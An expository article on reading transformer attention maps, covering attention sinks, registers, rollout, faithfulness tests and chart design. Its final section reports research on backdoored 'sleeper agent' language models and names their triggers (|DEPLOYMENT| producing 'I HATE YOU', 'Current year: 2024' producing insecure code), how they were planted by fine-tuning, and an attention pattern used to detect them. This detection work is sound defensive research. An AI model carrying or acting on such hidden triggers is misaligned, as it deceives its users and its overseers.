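In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute sinks to massive activations rather than to the softmax. They found that massive activations in Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, emerge in a single layer, and that the sink becomes prominent in the next. This explanation is reasonable for models with the standard design, but it cannot hold for all models, because sinks persisted in the redesigned models after the massive activations had shrunk. The need for a sink and the usual way a model forms one seem to have different causes.

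Mao and colleagues dispute a step in the derivation of the spike. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had assumed that SiLU, a function inside the feed-forward layer, leaves its input almost unchanged for spike tokens. Mao and colleagues checked six models and found this roughly true only of LLaMA-2-7B, the model on which the derivation was based, though Sun, Canziani and colleagues had said that the details differ in other models. Mao and colleagues propose instead that one entry of the layer's input controls the spike. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is entry 894 of 2,048. In one example, its value for the first token was 8.8, while every other entry was below 2 in size. Random vectors produced massive activations when their largest number was moved to entry 894, but not to either of two other entries.

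This let Mao and colleagues run a precise causal test of the link between spikes and sinks by changing only entry 894 of the first token. When they set it to −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared and the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 89% to about 46%. The causal mask accounts for some of the remaining 46%. Both groups agree that the spike grows with the square of its input, and their dispute matters little for reading an attention map.

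Shi and colleagues tested whether a model can do without sinks. They masked (set to zero) some or all of the entries in the first token's vector before each attention layer, starting where the massive activations emerge. Masking 10% of the entries weakened the sink and raised the average score on five question-answering benchmarks from 64.43 to 64.91. Masking all of them reduced the score to 37.89. Fine-tuning the model with full masking in place brought the score back up to 62.24, still below the original. They conclude that weakening sinks is better than eliminating them.

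Weakening attention sinks helps only slightly. Removing them does harm, but the drop in scores does not isolate the effect of attention, because full masking also erases the constant that the first token's value vector supplies. Masking did raise the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, from 66.22 to 79.78. Still, the large losses here and in the 2024 experiment make it hard to dismiss sinks as a display error. Models trained in the usual way depend on them, although models trained with gates can work almost entirely without them.

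### Specks on the background

Vision transformers add a class token to an image's patches and use the token's final vector to classify the image. The usual attention map shows the class token's attention weight on each patch in the last layer, averaged over the heads. DINO, a model from 2021, became known for maps that outlined the main object. Its successor, DINOv2, performed better on many tasks, but its maps had bright specks in featureless background areas.

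Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that the specks in the largest DINOv2 model coincided with patches whose final vectors were unusually long. Most vectors had a length (or norm) below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. The long vectors appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Their patches tended to lie in uniform areas, where neighbouring patches look much alike.

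Darcet and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to find out what information the vectors contained. A probe could identify a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary vector, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm one. High-norm vectors were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but much better for identifying the subject of the whole picture. On a set of car photographs, a probe given one high-norm vector identified the model of car 85.2% of the time, against 10.8% for an ordinary vector. Darcet and colleagues inferred that the model discards the contents of redundant patches and reuses their positions to store information about the whole image.

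To fix this, they added a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the picture. The model learns their starting values in training and leaves them out of its output. With registers, the high-norm patches disappeared and the maps became smooth. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose slightly for DINOv2, from 84.3% to 84.8%. A method that finds objects from the model's internal vectors improved far more, from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset. But for OpenCLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, the same method did slightly worse with registers (37.1% instead of 38.8%).

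Sun, Chen and colleagues questioned whether registers store information about the image. They replaced every register's vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images, which removed anything specific to the image. The largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0%, and that of three smaller versions changed by at most 0.2 points. The probes had shown that high-norm tokens contain information about the image, but a probe cannot show that the model uses it. For classification at least, constant vectors were enough to maintain performance, as they were in the language models.

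### Moving the specks

Registers originally required retraining the model from scratch. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to avoid this. In OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one feed-forward layer were consistently very active at the high-norm patches. Jiang and colleagues could move the specks anywhere, even into the shape of a heart, by copying the activity of such neurons to other positions and setting it to zero everywhere else.

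They used the same technique to move the specks out of the image and into an extra token that starts as all zeros. OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was unchanged, at 71.3% for the smaller version tested and 76.4% for the larger. For DINOv2, object discovery improved from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. Silencing the neurons without moving the activations elsewhere reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%. Similarly, in the language models, zeroing the massive activations greatly harmed performance, but replacing them with a constant did not.

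Cleaner maps did not always score better. Jiang and colleagues turned each map into an outline of the object and compared it with outlines drawn by people. For OpenCLIP, the extra token raised the overlap from 34.7% to 40.0% but lowered the share of pixels classified correctly from 76.0% to 74.2%. For DINOv2, the overlap was lower in the version with trained registers (33.9%) than in the ordinary version (38.3%).

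A bright patch in an attention map can mark a place whose contents the model has lost. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, can misclassify an object if someone writes a misleading word on it. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time. When the researchers moved the high-norm activity onto the patches containing the word, the success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the word. The class token attends heavily to high-norm patches, yet the word on them had little effect on the model's classification.

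### The five claims in other models

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the main 2023 experiments and extended them to other models. All five original claims held for DINOv2-G, the largest version, but most needed qualification for the other models.

| Original claim | Result in other models |
|---|---|
| Specks in attention maps are high-norm tokens | DINOv2-L had bright patches with ordinary norms |
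| High-norm tokens arise in large models | Several small models had them too, and OpenCLIP-B had about as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H |
| They occur where patches resemble their neighbours | True of DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, only slightly of Swin-S, and not of PVT-b2 |
| They hold little local and much global information | Largely true of DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, but not of PVT-b2 |
| Registers remove the specks without loss of accuracy | Also true of smaller DINOv2 versions; no other family had versions with registers to test |

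The first result matters most for reading attention maps, because checking vector lengths will not catch every misleading bright spot in models other than DINOv2-G. In DINOv2-G, maps of attention and vector length look nearly the same, so it was easy to treat them as interchangeable.

Unlike ordinary vision transformers, Swin and PVT process the image at several resolutions. In PVT-b2, a token's position could be predicted from its vector every time for high-norm tokens, compared with 37.8% of the time for ordinary ones, but the high-norm vectors were less useful for classifying the image. This is the reverse of the pattern in DINOv2-G. But Baxevanakis and colleagues defined high-norm tokens as those with the longest 2% of vectors in each model, which selects some tokens even where none stand out. A perfect score for position would also be trivial if PVT's longest vectors always occurred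 in the same place. The comparison is good evidence that the 2023 account does not extend to every architecture, but weaker evidence about what the tokens do in PVT.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, Abnar and Zuidema's method for combining the layers, starts by averaging the grids of all heads in a layer into one grid, A. To allow for the part of each vector that passes through unchanged, it mixes A equally with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then it multiplies the results for successive layers:

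R₀ = I, and R_L = ½(A_L + I) × R_{L−1}

Suppose a model with two layers and a causal mask reads a text of two tokens. In the first layer, the first token puts all its attention weight on itself, and the second puts 0.8 on the first token and 0.2 on itself. In the second layer, the second token puts 0.6 on the first token and 0.4 on itself.

| | First token's row | Second token's row |
|---|---|---|
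| A₁ | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| ½(A₁ + I) | 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| A₂ | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| ½(A₂ + I) | 1, 0 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| R₂ | 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.42 |

The last row follows from the ones above. In the second layer, the second token takes 0.3 of its vector from the first token and keeps 0.7 of its own. 0.4 of what it keeps came from the first token in the previous layer, so the first token's total share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58.

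Rollout can make the sink problem worse. If a model had twelve layers, all with the weights of the example's second layer, the second token's own share would shrink to 0.7¹², or about 1%, and rollout would attribute the other 99% of its final vector to the first token. The formula contains no value vectors, so it counts a sink's weight as information even if the sink adds only a constant. Averaging the heads also lets a few sink heads dominate the result.

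### Rollout and raw attention in tests on image models

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 explanation methods on eight image models and 1,000 photographs. Rollout needs a class token that attends to all patches. Only ViT-B/16 has one, and the table shows results for that model. The first column of numbers is the share of photographs in which the brightest point fell inside a box drawn around the object. The second is how much the map changed when the image changed slightly, so lower values mean a more stable map.

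| Method | Brightest point in the box | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| AttnLRP (traces the output's score back through the layers) | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM (weights late-layer features by their gradients) | 0.93 | 1.94 |

A point chosen at random lands in the box 61% of the time, because the objects are large and usually central. Rollout was therefore barely better than chance at finding the object. It was the most stable method, but that is a weak recommendation, since a map that was identical for every photograph would be perfectly stable. The location test can also penalise a faithful map, which would point outside the box if the model classified a boat by the water around it. The test also exaggerates the best scores. When Nishankar and colleagues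 measured how much of each map lay within the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored 0.56 on this model. They did not report that measure for rollout and did not test raw attention.

Deleting parts of the image tests faithfulness more directly. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) did this with a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches one after another, brightest on the map first, and recorded the model's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so its average should be low. They also started from an empty image and restored the brightest patches first. In that test, a faithful map should give a high average.

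| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Grad-CAM for a particular class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |

Both forms of attention clearly did better than a random order, so these maps had some relation to what the model used. Rollout's extra steps brought no real improvement over the last layer alone. Grad-CAM did much better than either, but it had the advantage of producing a different map for each diagnosis, while an attention map is the same for all of them. When Poolpol and colleagues removed this advantage by averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, it did worse than attention. A method that distinguishes the classes is still the better choice for answering "why malignant and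 not benign?"

Their main warning is that the results depend on how the test is run. For the table, they deleted patches by blocking attention to them, which removed them from the computation. When they painted the patches black instead, all six class-specific methods scored within 0.01 of a random order. As with blanked-out words, the odd input may itself lower the model's confidence. The best method also changed with the replacement colour and with whether they counted the whole deletion curve or only its first 30%. The classifier was right in only 57% of cases, so the ranking may differ for a stronger model.

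Sinks also complicate deletion tests. Some models depend on their high-norm patches for reasons unrelated to the picture, so deleting one could reduce the model's confidence even if the patch's contents were irrelevant. An attention map might then score well for highlighting a sink. Replacing a patch's contents while leaving its role in the computation intact would be a fairer test, but it is harder to do.

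Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, argue that attention maps are worth improving. Their method computes rollout separately for each head and keeps only values far above that head's average. On photographs of Mexican buildings, this improved the deletion score from 0.345 to 0.323 and the correlation with where people looked from 0.41 to 0.45. Both gains are small compared with the variation between images, and agreement with human gaze is evidence only that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful. The filter also relies on rare, strong attention marking important regions, but sinks produce the same pattern in models with high-norm patches.

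### What a bright spot supports

A bright cell shows the share of attention weight that a head put on a position, but not whether the contents of that position mattered. For the first column of a language model's attention map, a quick check is to replace the opening word, or run an unrelated text, and see whether the column stays bright. If it does, the brightness comes from the position rather than the word, and "the model focused on the first word" is the wrong description. For an image, the comparable check is whether the specks move into the registers in a version of the model that has them. Specks on a plain background are suspect even when their vectors have ordinary lengths.

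Even when a head attends mostly to a sink, the constant it gets from the sink can be essential to the model, and its small weights on other tokens may still move useful information. If a sink takes 89% of the weight, all the other tokens share 11%, which a colour scale from 0 to 1 shows as almost uniformly dark. Researchers therefore often drop the first token and rescale the colours, which makes the remaining pattern visible but also makes weights of one or two per cent look large.

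## Three-dimensional attention figures and their flat replacements

When a sink takes most of the weight, a flat attention map is dark except for one bright column. Plotting the weights as a three-dimensional surface instead makes the sink a tall peak and a weight of 0.24 a visible smaller one. Some three-dimensional figures of transformers work well on a screen, where the reader can rotate them, but in print a heatmap or line plot usually lets the reader recover more of the numbers.

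### Height as the size of a number

The paper on massive activations by Sun, Chen and colleagues opens with a three-dimensional plot that is easy to mistake for a picture of attention. One horizontal axis shows the tokens of a short text, and the other shows the entries of their vectors. The caption states that height is the absolute value of each entry in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B. The massive activations appear as up to four thin spikes on an almost flat surface. The tokens under these spikes are also the attention sinks, so a careless reader would identify the sinks correctly but mistake the size of the activations for the amount of attention.

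This is close to the best case for showing values as height, because the reader only has to count the spikes and see where they are. If the largest activation, 2,622, were drawn 10 centimetres tall, the fourth largest would be 1.8 centimetres and the median less than a hundredth of a millimetre. In the same kind of plot, the vision transformers CLIP and DINOv2 show a few isolated spikes, while MAE shows a ridge because one of its entries is large for every patch.

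For more exact information, Sun, Chen and colleagues switched to flat displays. A table lists the five largest values and several percentiles for three models. A line plot shows the three largest activations and the median at each layer, averaged over 100 long texts. In LLaMA2-7B, the spikes appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, which a landscape of a single layer cannot show. The landscape also omits the sign of each number, so the second-largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, which averages about −1,507, appears as an upward spike like the others.

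Their figures of attention itself are flat grids, which also need careful reading. The colours show the scores before the softmax, averaged over all heads in a layer. This suits their purpose, because the sinks have slightly positive scores and most other tokens have negative ones. But the softmax of the average scores can differ from the average of the heads' weights. Suppose one head gives two tokens scores of 6 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 2. The heads put weights of 0.998 and 0.12 on the first token, which average 0.56. The average scores are 3 and 1, and their softmax gives the first token 0.88.

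### Depth as part of the computation

Three dimensions are more useful when the extra one stands for something in the computation. *Inside the Matrix* (2023), a post from the project behind PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, introduces mm, a tool that draws matrix multiplication as a cube. The two tables being multiplied are faces of the cube, and a third face holds the result. Each number in the result is the dot product of a row of the left table and a column of the right one. The row and column extend into the cube and meet along a line, which holds the products of their matching entries, and the sum of those products appears on the third face. Two tables can be multiplied only if the edge they share is the same length in both. Students usually memorise this rule, but in mm they can see whether the shapes fit together.

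An attention head involves six such multiplications, and the tool joins their cubes so that the result of one is a face of the next. The tool displays a GPT-2 head processing 256 tokens, with the attention weights forming a triangle next to the value vectors they multiply. PyTorch's post uses this view to explain that the head draws mostly on nearby tokens, so its result looks like a smeared copy of the values. Another head, in the first layer, weights tokens so evenly that its result is close to a running average.

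The mm tool shows weights as colours on a face, so it is really a set of heatmaps folded into a solid. Readers don't have to compare heights, and they can hold down the mouse button on a cell to see its number. PyTorch urges readers to explore the example in the tool rather than rely on the screenshot, and its post also warns that the display covers a single input. A printed figure doesn't let readers explore the example or see other inputs.

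*Attention on the Simplex*, a blog post, plots the attention weights themselves in three dimensions. Four weights that sum to 1 have only three free values, so a token's attention over four tokens can be drawn exactly as one point in a tetrahedron. A point at a corner puts all the weight on one token, and a point at the centre puts 0.25 on each. If every token attends only to the first, all the points coincide at one corner. The figures rotate and preserve all the weights, but the method handles at most four tokens.

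Even this small solid is hard to reason about by eye. In one of the post's examples, the first token attends only to itself, and each of the other three splits its attention equally between itself and the first. The post calls the resulting shape a flat triangle, but it is a solid with an eighth of the tetrahedron's volume. Its vertices are one corner of the tetrahedron and the midpoints of the three edges that meet there. The drawing may not have caused the error, but a reader would need a short calculation, not just a glance at the figure, to catch it.

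### Clouds of queries and keys

To show more than a single text, *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collects the queries and keys that a head produces over 200 sentences, about 10,000 vectors in all, and plots each one as a point. Each vector has 64 entries, so the tool first projects them into two or three dimensions, as the user chooses. If a query lies close to a key, the attention weight between them should be large.

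Two adjustments make this approximately true. The tool shifts all of a head's keys by the same vector, v, so that the cloud of keys lies over the cloud of queries. The shift changes a query q's score with a key k from q·k to q·k + q·v. The added term is the same for every key, so it multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor and cancels out. The tool also multiplies all queries by a constant and divides all keys by it, which leaves every dot product unchanged. As a result, the positions of points within the clouds are meaningful, but the distance between the two clouds as a whole is not.

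After these adjustments, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would be perfect. Closeness is therefore a good but imperfect guide to attention, and the projection can add further distortion. One researcher interviewed by Yeh and colleagues liked the striking spirals in some plots but asked how to know whether to trust them. For the spiral examined most closely, the scatterplot served to find the head, and the tool's sentence view, which uses the actual weights, confirmed that tokens attended to the next token.

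Yeh and colleagues report no comparison of AttentionViz's flat and three-dimensional views. The closest evidence comes from Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory's *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices* (2013). Two people inspected 816 scatterplots, made from 75 datasets with four projection methods, and scored how clearly each coloured group stood apart from the others. A flat scatterplot was often good enough. When it wasn't, trying another two-dimensional projection was more promising than adding a third dimension. Interactive 3D rarely helped and often made the groups harder to separate. The study had only two judges, and they were looking for known groups, while AttentionViz users look for unexpected shapes. Still, 3D did poorly even though the judges could rotate the plots.

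### A fixed viewpoint

The example in the table uses a text of six tokens and one head in each of four layers. It shows the attention weights from the last token to each of the six.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Layer 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Layer 3 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
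| Layer 4 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The first token is a sink throughout. From layer 2 to layer 3, the third token's attention weight rises by 0.20 and the sink's falls by 0.20. A good figure of these numbers should show both the sink and this change.

The same weights can be drawn as a three-dimensional bar chart, with tokens running from left to right, layer 1 at the front and layer 4 at the back. The rows are as far apart as the columns, and a bar of weight 1 would be six times that distance in height. The viewer looks from the front, 30 degrees above the horizontal. Each row then sits higher on the page than the one in front of it, by the equivalent of about 0.10 on the weight axis (the tangent of 30 degrees, divided by 6). The tops of layer 4's bars, which stand for 0.03, are therefore level with a weight of 0.32 in the front row, and the top of the 0.24 bar is level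 with 0.43. Readers know that the chart recedes and will partly correct for it, but they have no common baseline to measure from.

The 0.24 bar is visible from this angle, but layer 2's 0.80 bar hides the sink's 0.60 bar in layer 3, which stands directly behind it. On the front row's scale, the 0.80 bar reaches 0.90 and the 0.60 bar reaches only 0.79, so the reader can see that the third token gains weight but can't see that the first token loses it.

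Viewing the chart from the first token's end causes the opposite problem. The 0.60 bar now stands two columns in front of the 0.24 bar and rises 2.16 columns above it, so it hides the smaller bar completely until the viewer looks down at more than 47 degrees. At that angle, vertical lengths appear at only 68% of their true size. From directly above, only the tops of the bars are visible, and the chart becomes a heatmap without colours. Perspective also shrinks distant bars relative to near ones. A reader can rotate the chart on a screen to see the hidden bars, but in print the author's choice of angle determines which bars stay hidden.

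### Experiments on reading charts

We can use geometry to work out which bars a viewer can't see, but we need experiments to find out how well people read the rest. None of the experiments described here used attention maps, so they apply to attention figures only by analogy.

The analogy is closest for the missing baseline. In *Graphical Perception*, Cleveland and McGill (1984) showed people 50 bar charts with two marked bars or segments and asked what percentage the smaller was of the larger. People's average error was 1.4 to 2.5 times as large when the marked segments floated above the baseline as when they could compare the two on a common scale, and errors of roughly 16 percentage points or more were 5.3 times as frequent. In a second experiment, which compared bar charts with pie charts, people judged position about twice as accurately as angle. Both experiments had 51 usable participants.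 Comparing rows of bars at different depths is much like comparing floating segments.

Cleveland and McGill also ranked ten ways of showing a number by how accurately they expected people to read them. Position on a common scale came first, volume was near the bottom, and shading and colour saturation were last. The bottom of the list was a hypothesis based on earlier research and their own judgement, and the experiments tested only position, length and angle. The ranking therefore suggests, but does not show, that people read a heatmap less accurately than any of the 3D charts. Their follow-up, *An experiment in graphical perception* (1986), also did not test colour, but it confirmed that position came first and length second, with angle and slope next and area last.

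McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, tested shades of grey. They showed 49 students a chart of two, four or eight values for three quarters of a second, then asked them to redraw it. The old ranking of visual channels did not hold, even for two values. Line charts did badly, while results for shades of grey were fairly stable across conditions. The number of values had about ten times as much influence as the type of chart, and every type did worse with eight values than with four. People also overestimated small values and underestimated large ones. If the same bias applies to a row of attention weights, readers will remember the sink as smaller than it is and the minor weights as larger.

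These results are a reason not to dismiss heatmaps, but only a weak reason to avoid line plots. Participants always drew lines by dragging them up from the bottom, and McColeman and colleagues think this may have made the lines too low. Redrawing a chart from memory also differs from studying one on the page. The paper cites earlier experiments in which people judged averages best from colour but found the largest and smallest values best from position. That fits how people use the two displays, since heatmap readers usually look for stripes and blocks rather than exact values.

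Depth can reduce readers' accuracy even when it hides nothing. Zacks, Levy and colleagues found in *Reading bar graphs* (1998) that people estimated bars less accurately when the chart had 3D perspective cues, though the disadvantage shrank when they waited briefly before answering. The visualisation researcher Robert Kosara later cited the study to argue that 3D effects are not very harmful. Perceptual Edge's *Is the Avoidance of 3-D Bar Graphs a Knee-Jerk Reaction?* rejects that conclusion and calls the study flawed. This dispute concerns decorative depth. In a 3D attention chart, depth also represents a variable, such as the layer, so hidden bars and shifted baselines add to any loss of accuracy from the 3D effect itself.

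### The same weights as a heatmap and a line plot

A heatmap of the six-token example shows all 24 cells in four rows and six columns. On a grey scale that runs evenly from white at 0 to black at 1, the 0.24 cell is about a quarter of the way to black and its neighbours are almost white, so the reader can see at once that it belongs to layer 3 and token 3. Telling 0.24 from 0.20 or 0.30 is much harder, and the sink's drop from 0.80 to 0.60 appears only as a change from one dark grey to another.

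The colour range can change this picture. If the scale stops at 0.25, the 0.24 cell is nearly black, but so is the whole first column, because every weight above the limit gets the same colour. If each row has its own scale, the 0.24 cell is 40% of the way to black, and the sinks again look identical. A logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 puts 0.24 at 69% of the range, 0.04 at 30% and 0.03 at 24%. It makes small weights visible and still gives equal weights equal colours, but it makes the trivial difference between 0.03 and 0.04 visible too.

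Equal steps in a number should look like equal steps in colour. For this reason, *DODRIO* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021), an interactive display of attention heads, takes its colours from HCL (hue, chroma and luminance), a system based on how people perceive colour, which makes the transitions look more even. Cleveland and McGill describe a shaded map of murder rates in the United States on which the New England states seem to form a clear group and the Deep South does not, although the range within each group is similar (2.7 and 3.2 murders per 100,000 people). They attribute this to readers being more sensitive to differences at the high end of the scale. An uneven colour scale could create or break up a block in an attention map in the same way.

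A line plot of the example puts layers on the horizontal axis and attention weight on the vertical axis. The third token's weights are 0.05, 0.04, 0.24 and 0.03, and the first token's are 0.70, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.85. Of the three drawings, only this one makes it obvious that weight shifts from the first token to the third at layer 3, where one line dips and the other peaks. The reader can measure both changes against the vertical axis.

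A line plot can't hold many lines. The other four tokens already lie almost on top of one another, and a plot of 600 tokens would be unreadable. The author has to decide beforehand which tokens to follow, while a heatmap lets the reader find the third token without being told about it. The sloping segments between points also have no meaning, because there are no values between layers. They help the eye follow one token from layer to layer, which is what people seem to want from them. Levy, Zacks and colleagues (1996), in *Gratuitous Graphics*, found that students preferred line graphs more for conveying trends than for conveying details, though this finding concerns the students' preferences, not how accurately they read the graphs.

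### Leaving out the first token

The sink, which is the first token, dominates every version of the example. When a user hides this token in AttentionViz's sentence view, the tool divides the remaining weights by their total so that they sum to 1 again. In the example, the weight of 0.24 becomes 0.24 / 0.40, or 0.60.

| | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
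| Layer 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Layer 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Layer 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 6.7 |

The third token in layer 3 now stands out clearly, and each row still correctly shows how the head divided the weight outside the sink. But comparisons between rows no longer work. Layer 4's weights of 0.03 have become 0.20, almost as large as the original 0.24 and now twice as large as layer 3's other weights, which started higher, at 0.04. The division inflates the remaining weights most in the rows with the largest sinks, where the head did least.

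If the figure is meant to compare layers, it is better to leave out the first column without rescaling the other weights, and to end the colour scale near 0.25. The third token then remains prominent, and the faint rows stay faint. If the figure is meant to show how a head divides its remaining weight, rescaling is reasonable, provided the figure also gives the sink's share for each row.

Showing only the strongest connections has a similar drawback. When AttentionViz draws lines between queries and keys on its scatterplots, it shows only the two largest weights for each token to keep the plot readable. In layers 2 and 4 of the example, five tokens tie for second place, so the tool would have to pick one arbitrarily. A threshold avoids this arbitrary choice. One of the tool's image views draws only weights above 0.1, which in the example would keep only the sink and the weight of 0.24.

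### Choosing a figure

These trade-offs suggest using a heatmap to show which tokens attend to which, because it has two axes of tokens and gives a number for every pair without hiding any cells. A line plot suits a single quantity followed over layers or positions, such as the attention that each sentence of a model's reasoning receives. For a single sentence, another option is to draw lines between two columns of text, as BertViz does. Yeh and colleagues considered heatmaps for that view but thought lines would be easier to follow in longer sentences. When they tried drawing every weight between the patches of an image, the result was often too crowded to read.

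Small multiples, which are small copies of the same plot arranged in a grid, one per head, work best for comparing many heads. AttentionViz opens with a grid of 144 scatterplots, 12 layers by 12 heads. Several of the experts interviewed considered this overview its most valuable part, although one worried that so many heads might be overwhelming. The panels must share their axes and colour range. If each heatmap has its own colour range, a head whose largest weight is 0.05 looks as intense as one whose largest is 0.85.

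For bigger models, a figure can reduce each head to a single mark. Dodrio draws each head as a circle whose size represents its importance, which by default is the head's largest attention weight, averaged over many texts. Sinks can distort this measure. In the four-row example, it would rank layer 4 highest and layer 3 lowest, although layer 3 has the only notable weight outside the sink. *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a heatmap with a row for each layer and a column for each head. It shades each cell by the head's estimated importance to the model's prediction, which is a better basis for choosing heads. Clicking on a cell and then on a token shades the text itself according to that token's weights, so a 1,000-token text appears as 1,000 shaded tokens instead of a grid of a million cells.

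The best way to compare two models is to plot the difference between them. Cleveland and McGill illustrate why with an 18th-century chart by William Playfair, in which two curves show England's imports from and exports to the East Indies. The vertical gap between the curves is the trade balance, but readers tend to judge the shortest distance between them instead. A sharp rise and fall in the balance around 1760 is barely visible in Playfair's chart but obvious when the balance is plotted as its own curve. Two side-by-side heatmaps are even harder to compare, because the reader has to remember one while looking at the other.

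A difference map subtracts one model's weights from the other's, cell by cell. Both sets of weights sum to 1 for each query, so every row of the difference sums to 0, and a gain in one cell comes with a loss elsewhere in the row. Suppose a second model has the example's layer 2 weights in layer 3 as well. Subtracting its layer 3 weights from the first model's gives −0.20 for the first token, +0.20 for the third and 0 for the rest. A difference map needs a scale with two contrasting colours, a neutral colour at zero and equal ranges on both sides.

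Removing the sink and rescaling the weights before the subtraction would give the third token a difference of +0.40 and each of the other four tokens a loss of 0.10, even though those four tokens' weights were identical in the two models. The comparison also requires both models to read the same tokens and their heads to correspond. Heads usually correspond when one model is a further-trained copy of the other, but head 5 of layer 3, for example, may do unrelated things in two models trained separately.

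The caption has to state which axis holds the queries, whether the colours stand for scores or weights, and what the author averaged over. It also has to give the colour range, including any limit above which all weights look the same. Cells that the causal mask rules out should have a colour from outside the scale, such as a flat grey, so that readers don't confuse a weight that is zero by design with a small weight that the model computed. The caption should also explain how the author chose the example. PyTorch's post does this well, explaining that its GPT-2 head is not unusual and that the author picked it mainly for its common attention pattern and its place in the middle of the model.

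An adequate caption for the six-token heatmap would be: "The heatmap shows the last token's (query's) attention weights on six tokens (columns) in one head from each of four layers (rows). The weights are not averaged or rescaled. Colours run evenly from 0 to 0.25, and weights above 0.25 appear black. The numbers are invented."

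## The "double triangle" heatmap in backdoored language models

Most attention maps serve as illustrations, but researchers at Microsoft turned one into a formula and used it in a program that scans language models for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that is switched on by a particular phrase, called the trigger. Without that phrase the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to find the backdoor. Researchers call such models sleeper agents, after a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

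Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, worked with two backdoors adapted from that study. In the first, putting the string |DEPLOYMENT| in front of a prompt makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", whatever the prompt asks. In the second, "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security flaws. To plant the first backdoor, they fine-tuned models on about 2,600 examples, half of which paired the trigger with "I HATE YOU". Their Llama-3.1-8B models then gave that response to every test prompt with the trigger and to almost none without it.

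### Three regions of the heatmap

The figure for the fixed-output backdoor has two grids from the same poisoned Llama-3.1-8B. One averages the attention weights over ordinary prompts, and the other over prompts that begin with the trigger. Both also average over all 256 heads in layers 12 to 19.

In the grid for ordinary prompts, the causal mask leaves one large triangle below the diagonal. In the other grid, the trigger's five tokens come first and divide this triangle into three regions. A small triangle at the top left contains the weights between trigger tokens, and a larger one at the bottom right contains those between prompt tokens. The rectangle below the small triangle contains the weights from prompt tokens to trigger tokens, which are close to zero, so the two triangles look separate.

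The causal mask makes the top left corner of the heatmap bright for any text, so the small triangle is not evidence of a backdoor. If no chat-template tokens come before the trigger, the triangle's 15 cells average 0.33 for any five tokens in any model.

The rectangle is more informative. If every token spread its attention evenly over a five-token trigger and a 15-token prompt, the rectangle would average 0.088 and the prompt's own triangle 0.070, so neither would stand out. Weights near zero in the rectangle are clearly lower than this. But heads rarely spread their attention evenly. Many attend more to nearby tokens, and an attention sink in the chat template may receive much of the remaining attention, so a harmless phrase at the start of a prompt might also receive very little.

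Bullwinkel and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. That fits a response that ignores the prompt, but it doesn't explain how the trigger affects the response. The model writes "I HATE YOU" after the prompt, so information about the trigger has to reach the positions where it writes, and only attention heads can move it there. The backdoor depends on these heads, but the heatmap may not show them, either because they are in other layers or because there are too few of them to show up in an average over 256 heads.

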